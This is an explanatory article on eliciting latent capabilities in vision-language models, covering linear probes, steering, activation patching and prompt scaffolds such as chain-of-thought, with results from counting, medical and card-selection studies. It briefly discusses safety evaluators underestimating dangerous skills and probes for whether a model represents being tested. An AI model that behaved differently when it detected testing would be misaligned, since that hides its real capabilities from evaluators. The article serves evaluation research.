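# Chain-of-thought, few-shot examples and high-stakes framing as ways to elicit latent capabilities in multimodal models

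## What latent capability and elicitation mean in a multimodal model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Experiments, most of them from 2025 and 2026 and on small models, suggest that when a VLM answers a question about an image wrongly, the network often contains the relevant information from the image, but the answer does not reflect it.

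A latent capability is something a model could do with its current weights (the numbers set by training) but does not do under ordinary prompting. Elicitation is any attempt to make a model show a capability it already has. Methods include prompting, further training (fine-tuning), directly changing the model's internal states (steering), and giving the model outside tools. Prompting is the simplest method because it requires no access to the model's internals.

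Counting is the plainest case. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) asked four open-weight VLMs, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to count the objects in pictures of one to nine objects on a white background. The smallest model, InternVL2-1B, got between 24% and 30% right, depending on how much the objects varied in shape and colour. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict the true count from the models' internal states. Three of the four classifier designs had F1 scores, which penalise both false positives and misses, above 80%. So a classifier can recover the correct count from the same run in which the model gives a wrong answer.

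### From picture to answer

A typical VLM has three parts, and *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) organises its tests around them. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (long lists of numbers), roughly one for each patch of the picture. A projection converts those vectors into the format of a language model's inputs, so the picture enters as a series of extra "words" next to the question. The language model (the decoder) then passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers, around thirty in a model with 7 billion parameters. At every layer, each position in the sequence has a hidden state, a vector that the layer updates with information from other positions.

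The answer comes out at the last position. Call the hidden state there, after the final layer, *h*. For every token *t* (a word or piece of a word) the model holds a vector *w*ₜ, and it computes the probability that *t* comes next as

p(t) = exp(*w*ₜ · *h*) / Σᵤ exp(*w*ᵤ · *h*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. (A rescaling of *h* comes first, which makes no difference here.) Under greedy decoding the model emits the most probable token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

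A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states to test what they encode. A probe fitted to the same *h* has nearly the same form as the model's own last step. It has a vector *v*ₖ for each possible count *k* and guesses the *k* with the largest *v*ₖ · *h* (plus a constant). The model learned the *w*ₜ from everything it was trained to write, while the experimenter fitted the *v*ₖ to labelled examples of one question, so the two sets may disagree about a given *h*.

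*RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) made this comparison on videos of repeated movements. In artificial clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were within one of the true count in 0.0% of cases, while a linear probe on the same final state was within one in 93.5%. The model's answers clustered around a few numbers regardless of what the clip showed.

### Encoded, used and expressed

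"The model knows the count" could mean several things, which an invented example helps distinguish. A user shows a model a photograph of seven people in a dinghy and asks, "How many people are in the boat? Answer with one number." The model answers "5".

The count is *encoded* if an outside classifier can recover it from the model's hidden states across many such photographs. It is *used* if changing the count inside the model changes its answer. It is *expressed* if the answer states it.

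Suppose a probe decodes a count of seven people in the dinghy from the model's hidden state. If an experimenter edits the hidden state until the probe decodes three, and the model's next-token probabilities don't change, then the count was encoded but not used. A model can also use the count without expressing it. Suppose it gives "5" a probability of 60% and "7" a probability of 5% for dinghies in general, but 45% and 35% for this photograph. The seven people affected the probabilities, but greedy decoding still prints "5". A correct answer doesn't show that the model counted, either. Shown a racing eight, a model may answer "9" because such boats carry eight rowers and a cox, and it would give the same answer if one of them were missing.

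Tests with edited images provide examples of models encoding information that they don't use in their answers. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used 197 pairs of images in which an edit changes the correct answer, such as an ostrich and the same ostrich with a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for both images. Yet in about half of the errors where the model gave the usual count (49.8%, and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version), a probe at some middle layer put most of its probability on the edited count. Zhou et al. also transplanted hidden states at the last position from the run on the edited image into the run on the normal one. Transplants in the middle layers barely changed the answer's probabilities, while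 those in the late layers changed them noticeably more. There is less reason to expect a better prompt to help with the remaining errors, because the probe found no such strong trace of the correct count.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) report the same sort of gap across ten VLMs in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. Their opening example is a model that calls a blue banana yellow. Models that answered wrongly encoded the visual evidence as strongly as models that answered correctly.

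Steering gives more direct evidence about whether a model uses the information a probe finds. El-Shangiti and colleagues shifted InternVL2-1B's hidden state away from the probe's direction for the count the model had given and towards the direction for the true count. On one set of images, this raised accuracy from about 27% to about 46%, while shifts in random directions did not help. The experiment shows that the model's output can respond to count information, but not how much the model uses that information without intervention. The researchers also had to know the true count to choose the shift, and they tested only this model.

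Whether a model uses the information it encodes also depends on the question. Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, studied a small grid game in which one player holds a lever that keeps a gate open for another. They steered four VLMs along a direction that encodes whether the lever-holder saw the other player pass through. For one lever-holder, this changed 15% to 41% of the answers about what that player saw, but at most 6% of the answers about whether the player should now let go. Majumdar and colleagues describe information that is present but barely used for a question, as in the second case, as "encoded but unread".

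"Encoded", for its part, always means encoded at some place and for some classifier. Chandhok and colleagues tested models of 2023 and 2024 on pictures of one to four objects. Probes on the output of the vision encoder and of the projection were right more than 90% of the time, against 25% to 82% for the written answers. A probe on the decoder's output did hardly better than the written answer. In these older models, then, the count seems to have gone missing on the way through the language model, whereas Khoshnoodi and Bargal found it still present at the very end. The methods differ too: the older study averaged the hidden states over all positions, the newer one took the last position alone. And a probe can miss things. On questions about left, right, above and below, LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters answered 74% correctly, while the probe on its vision encoder reached only about 50%.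 A language model without access to the images was at chance on these questions, so the position of the objects must have come through the encoder in some form that the probe could not read. (How to tell a trustworthy probe from a misleading one is a subject of its own.)

The evidence that models can answer correctly without relying on the picture is weaker. Zhou and colleagues blurred images step by step until no outline was recognisable. On RePOPE, a set of yes/no questions about which objects a picture contains, about half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of those were correct. This accuracy is less striking than it looks because unchanged answers necessarily score the same on the blurred pictures as on the sharp ones. A model might also have used the sharp picture to answer correctly, then defaulted to the same "yes" when the picture became unreadable.

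A model has a latent capability only if it can produce the answer itself under some workable conditions, so encoding a fact is not enough. A probe learns from labelled examples what to look for, but the model has no probe to use when it answers. Khoshnoodi and Bargal explicitly do not treat their probe's accuracy as evidence of capability. A good probe result is still a reason to try elicitation.

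### Three prompt scaffolds

A prompt scaffold is text added around an unchanged question to improve how the model answers it. The picture and the model's weights also stay the same. Three kinds matter most here, and Majumdar and colleagues tried versions of all three. The samples below are invented, and each would go before the question about the dinghy.

Chain-of-thought (CoT) asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers:

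> Go through the boat from bow to stern and note each person you can see. Then count your notes. Then answer.

The notes are meant to carry information from the hidden states into the text. Whatever the model writes becomes part of its input, so a correct list of seven people could help it give the right number even when it fails to count them directly from the picture.

Few-shot examples are solved examples placed in the prompt before the question:

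> In another photograph two people are rowing and a third sits at the rudder. How many people are in the boat? 3.

A few-shot example can include its own picture or, as here, describe one in words. It shows the model what kind of answer the question calls for, but the model may also copy the "3" from the example.

High-stakes framing stresses the harm of a wrong answer or the reward for a right one:

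> The coastguard will send life jackets according to your answer. If the number is too low, someone may drown.

High-stakes framing contains no information about how to count. It can help only if the model could already give a better answer and something like extra care brings that answer out. This makes it the purest test of latent capability among the three methods, and perhaps the least promising.

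Few-shot prompting and chain-of-thought were both developed on text models. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI showed that GPT-3, a text model, could do tasks it had not been fine-tuned for when the prompt included a few solved examples. In 2022 researchers at Google added written-out reasoning to such examples and found that large text models became much better at arithmetic word problems. The original chain-of-thought prompt was therefore also a few-shot prompt, and the instruction to reason step by step, without examples, followed later that year. In both cases the text of the problem contained everything the model needed. A VLM first has to extract that information from an image, and success with text does not show whether a prompt can help with that.

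### Two claims from the same test

People use prompt tests to argue that a model can do a task after all, because a scaffold succeeded where the plain question failed. They also use them to argue that a model cannot do a task, because every scaffold failed.

Showing that a model cannot do a task takes much more evidence than showing that it can. One prompt that brings the model to the accuracy that counts as success is enough to show that it can, provided that the prompt did not give the answer away and the success was not a fluke among many attempts. Showing that it cannot means establishing that the model would fall short of that accuracy under every prompt anyone might write, and a test covers perhaps a dozen of them. This is even harder if "can" means that the system would reliably succeed if it "tried", a sense used by some philosophers and quoted in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability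 Evaluations* (2025).

Safety evaluators meet this problem whenever they want to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the aim of capability elicitation as finding the score a model would probably reach with as much prompting, fine-tuning and extra computation as a motivated bad actor would put in. It cites an attempt on a cybersecurity benchmark in which tools, chain-of-thought and other techniques raised performance by up to 20 times. It also notes that there is no clear point at which to stop, because some further improvement is always possible.

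An evaluator who stops eliciting too early underestimates the model, and readers often cannot tell. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether the mode was on or off. They estimate that about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. They view a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the capability as a claim about one test configuration.

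Probe results can also lead to the opposite error, overestimating a model. A clinic that wants to log a patient's exercises might read that a video model's internal states encode the number of repetitions with high accuracy, and buy the model for that reason. But the clinic would receive the counts the model writes down, which Khoshnoodi and Bargal found to be wrong for long sets.

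## Checking that the information is encoded before prompting for it

If every prompt fails, the model may never have extracted the relevant information from the image, in which case no wording could have helped. A linear probe can test for this before anyone compares many prompt variants on the same questions and models. The probe needs a few hundred labelled images and access to the model's hidden states, so outsiders can use it only on models with public weights.

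### Training the probe

Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) follow a fairly standard procedure in *MedProb*. They gave VLMs multiple-choice questions about medical images from PATH-VQA (pathology), SLAKE and VQA-RAD (both radiology). For each question, they ran the model on the image, question and answer options, and saved every layer's hidden state at the last input position. Then they trained a separate probe for each layer on up to 1,000 of these states, each labelled with the correct option.

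The probe is a logistic regression. Given a hidden state *h*, it assigns answer *k* the probability

P(k | h) = exp(*v*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ · *h* + *b*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Training adjusts the vectors *v*ₖ and the constants *b*ₖ to give the correct answers a high probability, while a penalty keeps the vectors small. The penalty matters because a hidden state often has thousands of entries. With only 1,000 examples, a probe without a penalty can fit almost any labels, including random ones.

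A probe should be judged only by its accuracy on items outside its training set. If researchers train a probe on each of thirty layers and use the same items to pick the best one and to score it, its score will be too high. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore choose the layer on a validation set and report accuracy on a separate test set. El-Shangiti and colleagues choose the layer with the highest score on their held-out images, so their best counting scores are probably a little too high. (Chance is about 11% for nine possible counts, so this can't explain scores above 80%.) A probe can also succeed by matching near-duplicates, such as a photograph of a dinghy in the training set and a crop of it in the test set, so all versions of an image belong on the same side of the split.

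The probe doesn't need many labels. On PATH-VQA, 50 training examples were enough for more than 71% accuracy in all three models that Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested. Using 1,000 examples added about 12 points, with little gain after 500.

A low probe score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the information may be in another place or another form. One of El-Shangiti and colleagues' four probe designs computed a single number from the hidden state and rounded it to the nearest count. This probe was unreliable, especially in later layers, but one with separate weights for each count did well on the same states. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes probes on the vectors that carry information from the image positions to later ones. On tasks such as matching points across images, the best of these vectors did better than the language model's visual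 input. A tester whose probe fails at the last position should try the image positions before concluding that the information is gone.

### Comparing it with the model's own answers

The tester has to run the probe and the model on the same items. Suppose there are 200 held-out photographs of boats, and the question for each is whether the boat is carrying more than six people. The probe gets 160 right and the model gets 100 right. Both are right on 90 photographs, only the probe is right on 70, only the model is right on 10, and neither is right on 30. A better prompt might recover the answers to the 70 that only the probe got right.

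The probe's 70 correct answers on the model's 100 errors should be compared with the about 50 that random guessing would get right on a yes/no question. Reporting the probe's accuracy on these errors separately is also useful because a probe can reach a high overall score by succeeding on the same easy images as the model.

McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired results, uses only the items on which the two disagree (here 70 and 10). Nourbakhsh and colleagues applied it to three models on three collections and found that the probe did significantly better in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B on VQA-RAD, where the probe led by 5.1 points on 263 questions.

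How the tester scores the model's answers also affects the gap. A model may give the right option the highest probability but then write something that the scoring program can't parse, or write out reasoning that leads to a different option. Option-likelihood scoring avoids both problems because the model doesn't write anything. For each option *o*, the tester computes log P(*o* | image, question), the log-probability that the model would produce that option as its answer, and takes the option with the highest value.

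In the same nine comparisons, free-text answers averaged 59.8%, option-likelihood scoring 64.4% and the probe 78.6%. Changing only the scoring, with the same prompt and model, therefore removed about a quarter of the apparent gap between free-text answers and the probe. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call the option-likelihood score an upper bound on what prompting can extract without decoding. That seems too strong, because the score comes from one prompt and another prompt could shift the probabilities. For LLaVA on PATH-VQA, it was even lower than the free-text score (45.8% against 49.6%).

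The order of the options can also distort prompted accuracy. InternVL3-1B's prompted accuracy differed by 10.5 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, while its probe's accuracy differed by 2.1 points. A tester who keeps the order fixed may mistake a bias toward the letter A for missing knowledge.

Output probabilities can also show when an answer is likely to be wrong. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small VLMs on photographs with six kinds of damage, such as compression, camera shake and poor lighting. It compared the confidence stated in each model's output with the average probability of the answer's tokens. Both were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no information. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated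 confidence hardly varied and typically scored about 0.5, while its token probabilities scored between 0.92 and 0.99. SmolVLM's output rarely included a usable confidence, and its token probabilities scored between 0.54 and 0.92.

Under severe underexposure, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its confidence barely changed, and the token probabilities no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities are therefore least useful when the image has lost the information. They can also indicate only that an answer is wrong, not what the right one is, which is a weaker form of latent knowledge than an encoded count.

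El-Shangiti and colleagues also trained probes to predict from InternVL2-1B's hidden states whether its count was wrong. The probes reached F1 scores above 90%, but the model was wrong on 70% to 76% of the images. If F1 treats errors as the class to detect, a rule that flagged every answer as wrong would score between 82% and 86%.

### What probes have found in VLMs

Counting is a narrow task, and the gap between probes and written answers is larger on some others. Chandhok and colleagues also tested models on dog breeds and bird species. For the four models that produce text, probes on the vision encoder averaged 90% to 93%, while written answers averaged 12% to 28%. The projection into the language model lost little of this information, but a probe on the decoder's output averaged only 30% to 45%.

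That last figure is discouraging for anyone planning a prompt sweep. The vision encoder had separated the breeds, but by the end of the network a linear probe could no longer recover most of them, at least from hidden states averaged over all positions. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to the training that connects the vision encoder to the language model. Only 0.17% of the examples in LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned fine-grained dog breeds. If they are right, the language model never learned to connect these visual features with the breed names, so a prompt has nothing to bring out. InstructBLIP looks more promising on birds, where the probe on its decoder output scored 60.7%, against 13.0% for its written answers.

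By contrast, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that VLMs often performed near chance on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between two images, even where a direct readout of their own vision encoders did well. Probes at every layer were about as accurate as the vision encoder, so the information was still present throughout the model. The models' multiple-choice answers also resembled those they gave without the image.

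*Hidden in plain sight* also tried something close to an automated prompt search, placing 1, 5 or 10 extra vectors in front of the prompt and letting an optimiser adjust them to improve the answers. The gains were small and tailed off after one to five vectors. An optimiser can reach inputs that correspond to no words, so these results suggest that written prompts would not help much on these tasks either. The evidence isn't conclusive, because most prompt scaffolds are longer than ten vectors and the search did not test whether written reasoning would help.

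Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, started from the output instead. He blurred the part of each image that the question was about and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved:

VSI = KL( p(· | image, question) ‖ p(· | blurred image, question) ).

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of the items had a VSI below 0.05, meaning that the blur had little effect. Zhang took 83 items on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to the blur by this measure and trained linear probes on each model's vision encoder to distinguish the blurred images from the originals. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, but blurring changed the models' most probable token on only 2% to 11% of the items.

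Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of about 0.66 to 0.71 for each model. The subtraction exaggerates the problem, because a probe that had learned nothing would score 50% on this two-way task, while a model that ignored the blur would score 0%. Even that probe would show a gap of about 0.4 to 0.5 here. More importantly, the probe detects blur, which the question isn't about. A model can correctly keep answering "yes" to "Is there a dog?" when the dog is blurry. The result shows that a change in the image reached the encoder and mostly did not affect the output, but it does not show that the encoder held the answer to any question the model got wrong.

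The probes of Zhou and colleagues are closer to what a tester needs, because they predict the answer itself, and the figures of 49.8% and 62.5% cover only the model's errors. But the criterion was generous. The probes were small neural networks, which can pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss. An error counted as a success if the true count got more than half of the probability at any one intermediate layer where the probe was generally reliable, so the probe had many chances to succeed. A natural check would be to count how often the same search finds a number that is neither the true count nor the usual one.

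### Why a high score can mislead

Some of what a probe learns from labelled examples may be specific to the dataset they came from. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a probe for InternVL3-1B on PATH-VQA, it scored 82.2% on new PATH-VQA questions but only 57.4% on SLAKE, where the model's own written answers scored 75.7%. A probe trained on VQA-RAD, which shares SLAKE's subject matter, scored 75.2% on SLAKE. After the model was fine-tuned on PATH-VQA, its written answers did about as well as the probe on that dataset, which suggests that training on labels accounted for much of the original gap.

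Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this in 2019, in work on text models. The experimenter trains the same kind of probe a second time with random labels in place of the true ones. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy with true labels − accuracy with random labels.

If a probe gets 85% accuracy on the true labels and 60% on the random ones, its selectivity is 25 points. The 60% indicates that the probe can memorise a good deal by itself.

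Hewitt and Liang's control task gave each word one random label and kept it wherever the word occurred, so a probe that memorised words could do well on new sentences. Chandhok and colleagues used a shuffled-label control for their image probes. If every test image is new and its label is random, even a probe that has memorised its training data can't beat chance, so subtracting the control accuracy removes only chance accuracy. A stricter control for a VLM would assign a random answer to each distinct question, or to each type of object, and keep it fixed across the training and test images.

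Even a probe with high selectivity may not be using the image, because the last hidden state also reflects the question, and some questions have a likely answer without any image. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested this by replacing every image with a black one and retraining the probe. On VQA-RAD, the probes for Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 76.0% and 75.3% to 68.4% each, which is about as accurate as the models' written answers with the real images (68.1% and 69.6%). So on VQA-RAD, most of the probe's lead over the written answers depended on the image, but the probe got most of its correct answers without one. On SLAKE, the image added 15 to 16 points to the probe's accuracy. Pairing each question with the wrong image gave similar results. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report these controls for SLAKE and VQA-RAD but not for PATH-VQA, where the probe's lead over the written answers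 was largest.

The wording of the prompt can also change what the probe finds. The clearest evidence comes from text-only models. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a model represents that it is being tested. The usual method takes the average hidden state on prompts that announce a test, subtracts the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use, and treats the difference as the direction for "being tested". Noël wrapped identical task texts in 36 combinations of such wordings. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), while two from different wordings had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

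Changing the wording even reversed the correlation between model size and signal strength. Across four models from one family, it ranged from +0.94 to −0.82 in three of the wordings. Noël's directions are simple differences of averages, so a logistic probe on a VLM may not vary as much. But a prompt sweep changes the wording on purpose, and a probe trained on hidden states from the plain question may not work on those produced under a page of instructions. The information may also be easier or harder to decode there. It is safer to train and test the probe under several of the wordings that the sweep will use.

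Nourbakhsh and colleagues read through 300 responses and also found cases where the prompted model was right and the probe was wrong. These questions required combining several clinical findings or producing specific medical terms, which was more than a linear probe could decode from one layer. The model can use its later layers and the text it generates to work out an answer that no single hidden state contains in finished form, so a weak probe result on such questions is a poor reason to cancel a sweep.

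### Testing whether the model uses the information

All of this evidence is correlational. To find out whether the encoded information affects the answer, an experimenter has to intervene, and the available interventions test slightly different things.

For their steering test, El-Shangiti and colleagues changed the hidden state as follows:

*h*′ = *h* + α · r · (*v*_true − *v*_given) / ‖*v*_true − *v*_given‖,

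where *v*_true and *v*_given are the probe's vectors for the true count and for the count the model had given, r is the typical size of an entry in *h*, and α sets the strength. Random directions brought no such gain, so disturbance alone can't explain it. But because the formula contains the true count, pushing a model towards "seven" and getting "7" shows only that the direction controls the output, which could hold even if the model had never counted anything. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* describes the same kind of control with a false answer: steering made open-weight models treat a red flower as blue.

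An intervention is more informative when it improves the answers without containing them. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) used the attention patterns in a model's deep layers to find the image regions that held the evidence, then highlighted them by masking. Accuracy rose across several model families with no further training. The masking added no description of what was in the regions, so the improvement had to come from information the models could already extract. This result is also the best reason to hope that a prompt sweep will work, since a prompt might direct a model to the same regions.

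Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. The model produced the copied state itself, so there is no worry that the experimenter has pushed the network into a state it would never reach. Zhou and colleagues used this method to copy states from runs on edited images into runs on normal ones. They measured the change in the margin, which is the model's raw score (logit) for the edited count minus its raw score for the usual count. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, copying the state just before layer 27 moved the margin by 0.067 on average, and copying it just after that layer moved the margin by 0.223. Nearly all of the increase came from the layer's attention step, in which the last position collects information from the others.

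Copying at the final layer moved the margin by 0.301, which is the whole average difference between the two runs, because a copy at this point reproduces the edited image's output. This raises the odds of the edited count relative to the usual one by about 35%, so even a complete swap rarely changes the answer. The small effects in the middle layers suggest that the count the probe decoded at the last position had little influence in those layers. They don't show that the model ignored the count at other positions, because the image positions still held the normal picture and layer 27 went on to draw from them.

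Removal subtracts the component of the activation *h* along a unit direction *u*, giving *h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u*. If the answers get worse, and removing a random direction doesn't have the same effect, the model was relying on *u*. This is the most direct test of whether the model normally uses a direction, but it is hard to apply to latent capabilities. A model that already answers at chance can't get much worse, so the experimenter has to measure changes in the answer probabilities or test on items that the model gets right. A null result is also ambiguous, since the network may hold a second copy of the information in another direction or at another position.

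### Before the first prompt

Many questions depend on simpler ones about what is in the picture, and the simplest check is to ask those directly. This needs no access to hidden states, and testers should do it whatever the probe shows. For example, to answer "Are there enough life jackets for everyone on board?", a model has to count the people and the life jackets, so a tester should ask for each count separately, on the same images. If the model can't give the counts, a failed attempt to elicit the comparison is not evidence about its ability to compare.

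A model may still answer the smaller question correctly from its training rather than from the image, so the images should vary. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), a study of visual illusions, gives a good criterion: the model's answer should change when an edit changes the correct answer, and otherwise stay the same. Adding an eighth person to the dinghy should change the count, but repainting the hull should not. Many models in that study kept the same answer when the deciding detail had changed. Counting an original image and its edited version as correct only when both answers are right removes most of the credit for answers that don't depend on the image.

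When a model passes this check, its answers are better evidence than a probe, because they show that it can express the information as well as encode it. The model may still be unable to use that information to answer the larger question, but a prompt might plausibly change that.

When the task is itself a perceptual question, such as counting, the tester has no simpler question to ask and must rely on the probe as evidence. The tester needs to measure the probe's accuracy on the items the model gets wrong, using the sweep's wordings, and compare it with that of a blank-image probe and a random-label probe. The model's baseline should come from option likelihoods as well as written answers, with the options in varying order. A causal test is desirable, but few testers will have one for their own model and task. If the probe does no better on the model's errors than the blank-image probe,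 a sweep might still find a prompt that works, and that would be a real result. But if the sweep fails too, the tester can't tell whether the model withheld the answer or never had it.

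## Prompting with chain-of-thought and other reasoning instructions

A reasoning instruction gives information a second route from the picture to the answer, through the text that the model writes first (the rationale). With *x* for the image and question, *c* for the instruction and *r* for the rationale, the model no longer chooses its answer *a* from p(a | x) but from

p(a | x, c, r).

The image is still part of *x*, so the model can still use it directly when answering. But a false statement in the intermediate text can influence the answer as easily as a true one.

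Reasoning instructions differ in what they make the model write. Suppose the question is whether a boat has enough life jackets for everyone on board. "Think step by step" lets the model choose the content of the rationale, so it might count people and jackets or might write general remarks about safety at sea. "Describe what you see first", often called visually grounded CoT, focuses the rationale on the picture, so the model is more likely to write down both counts before comparing them. Extract-then-select is stricter, requiring the model to fill in a fixed record, such as one line per person and one per jacket, and then answer from that record.

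Some instructions have the model revisit an answer it has already given. A verification prompt tells it to check the answer against each requirement, which can help when an answer is easier to check than to find. A review prompt only tells it to reconsider, without specifying what to check. Either can correct a small mistake, although the old answer is now part of the input and may bias the new one. A tester can also give the model more tokens to reason with (a larger reasoning budget). This leaves room to work through cases one by one, but doesn't direct the model to any part of the image.

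### Choosing cards that fit together

Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, tried several of these instructions on a task that separates reading a picture from combining the information in it. The picture shows up to eight cards, each with a cost, a weight, a value, a colour, a type and a list of compatible cards. In the harder versions, the model has to pick three cards that fit cost and weight budgets, include a required colour, stay within a limit on types and are all compatible with one another. Only one set is correct, and eight cards give 56 possible sets, so a random guess would succeed 1.8% of the time.

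When asked about one card at a time with the whole grid in view, Qwen2.5-VL-3B read every field of every card correctly in 362 of 400 eight-card grids, but it picked the valid set in only 5.8% of those 362 grids. Four models' hidden states also contained a moderate trace of the solution before the models wrote anything. Linear probes on these states predicted whether a given card belonged to the valid set with an AUROC of about 0.7.

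Dai and colleagues then ran four prompts on the same 400 grids: a direct request for the chosen cards, a general review, extract-then-select, and extract-then-select plus a check of every constraint. The last column below shows a different test, in which a program makes the selection. All figures are percentages of valid answers with eight cards.

| Model | Direct | Review | Extract, select | Extract, select, verify | Extract–Solve (program selects) |
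|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.75 | 1.50 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 92.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.75 | 0.00 | 10.50 | 10.50 | 96.75 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10.25 | 8.00 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.00 | 30.50 | 10.25 | 10.50 | 89.50 |

Writing out the cards first helped three of the four models a little when there were four cards, and so only four possible sets (Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 53.25% to 62.25%), but it helped none of them when there were eight. The added check made almost no difference at eight cards, probably because a check can reject a wrong set but the model still has to find the right one among the remaining 55.

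Review had the most uneven results. It raised Gemma-3-12B's score from 24.75% to 61.75% with six cards and more than doubled it with eight, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 71.50% to 0.75% with four cards. Poor choices can't explain that drop, because picking three of the four cards at random would succeed a quarter of the time. Most of the responses must have contained no answer the scorer could use, and Dai and colleagues report that review often led to output outside the required format. The Qwen figures are therefore weak evidence of whether reconsidering improved the selection.

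### More room to reason

The largest gain from prompting came in a separate test on 195 eight-card grids. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct answered each grid twice, once giving only its answer and once reasoning through every card and constraint before writing the final answer in a second step. Its score rose from 5.64% with the answer alone to 48.21% with the two-step method. Answers changed from invalid to valid on 89 grids and from valid to invalid on 6, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Because the two-step run changed both the instructions and the amount of text, the comparison can't separate their effects.

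Most of the remaining 51.79% seem to have failed because the scorer could not parse a set of cards from the response, though Dai and colleagues attribute these failures to a gap in combining evidence that persists despite explicit reasoning. Only 104 of the 195 final responses (53.33%) contained a parseable set, and 94 were valid. If an answer had to be parseable to count as valid, then 91 of the 101 failures had no readable answer, and the model was right in about 90% of the cases where it gave one. That percentage is probably too high for the whole set, since the unreadable responses may belong to the harder grids. Still, the test suggests that this model could solve many more of these grids than its direct answers indicated.

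Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version of the same model trained to reason at length, got 0.00% and 0.51%. In the answer-only run, it hit the 2,048-token limit on all 195 grids without giving a final answer. In the two-step run, it hit the 256-token limit for the final answer on all 195. The scores reflect these limits and don't measure what the model can do. A tester can avoid this problem by reporting the share of truncated and unparseable responses next to every accuracy score, and by raising the limit until that share is small.

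### Handing the selection to a program

In Extract–Solve, the model only transcribes the cards, and a program checks every possible set and returns the one that fits. The program used the same transcriptions that the models produced in the extract-then-select test, so the two columns of the table differ only in whether the model or the program selected the set. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 5.25% when it made the selection itself and 92.25% when the program did. The model rarely found the set even though it had already written the facts it needed into its context.

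The program had two advantages. It received the constraints in machine-readable form, so it did not depend on the model understanding them. Dai and colleagues also wrote the rules for reading the transcriptions after seeing the formats the models had used, which is why they call the analysis exploratory.

Extract–Solve depends on complete transcriptions. Of 4,800 transcriptions, 3,137 led to exactly one solution, which was always correct. Another 1,553 lacked at least one card. Gemma-3-4B scored only 0.50% because it left out cards in 1,151 of its 1,200 transcriptions. All the incomplete transcriptions ended before the 768-token limit, so the limit did not cause the omissions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did worse with four cards (36.50%) than with eight because it left out cards in 252 of the 400 four-card grids.

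Extract–Solve shows that the models could read the cards in bulk and write down what they read. It doesn't show that they could combine the facts, because the program did that. Someone who needs working answers may not care about the difference, but a report on the models' own capabilities has to distinguish what the models did from what the program did.

### Scoring the output that the prompt requests

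Option-likelihood scoring avoids parse failures, and it works for a direct question. Trouble starts when the tester adds "Let me think step by step." and still reads the probabilities of the answer letters at the very next position. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, call this CoT-prefix scoring. The scorer takes the letter with the highest

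p(a | x, c),

although the prompt has set the model up to write a rationale *r* first, after which the relevant quantity would be p(a | x, c, r).

Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 80.76% of the 4,241 test questions in ScienceQA, about half of which come with an image, when the prompt ended after the answer options. When Li and colleagues added the step-by-step sentence but still read the answer letters immediately, before the model wrote any reasoning, accuracy was 45.48%. A linear probe trained separately for this prompt on the same hidden states got 78.94%. When they let the model write its reasoning and took the answer from the text, accuracy was 75.24%, counting 215 responses without a recognisable choice as errors. Excluding those responses gives about 79%, which is close to both the probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy with the original prompt.

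A low score under CoT-prefix scoring can therefore be mistaken for a latent capability. If the probe succeeds but the text scored as the answer is wrong, a tester might conclude that the model encodes something it can't express. Here the model could express it once the tester let it finish its response.

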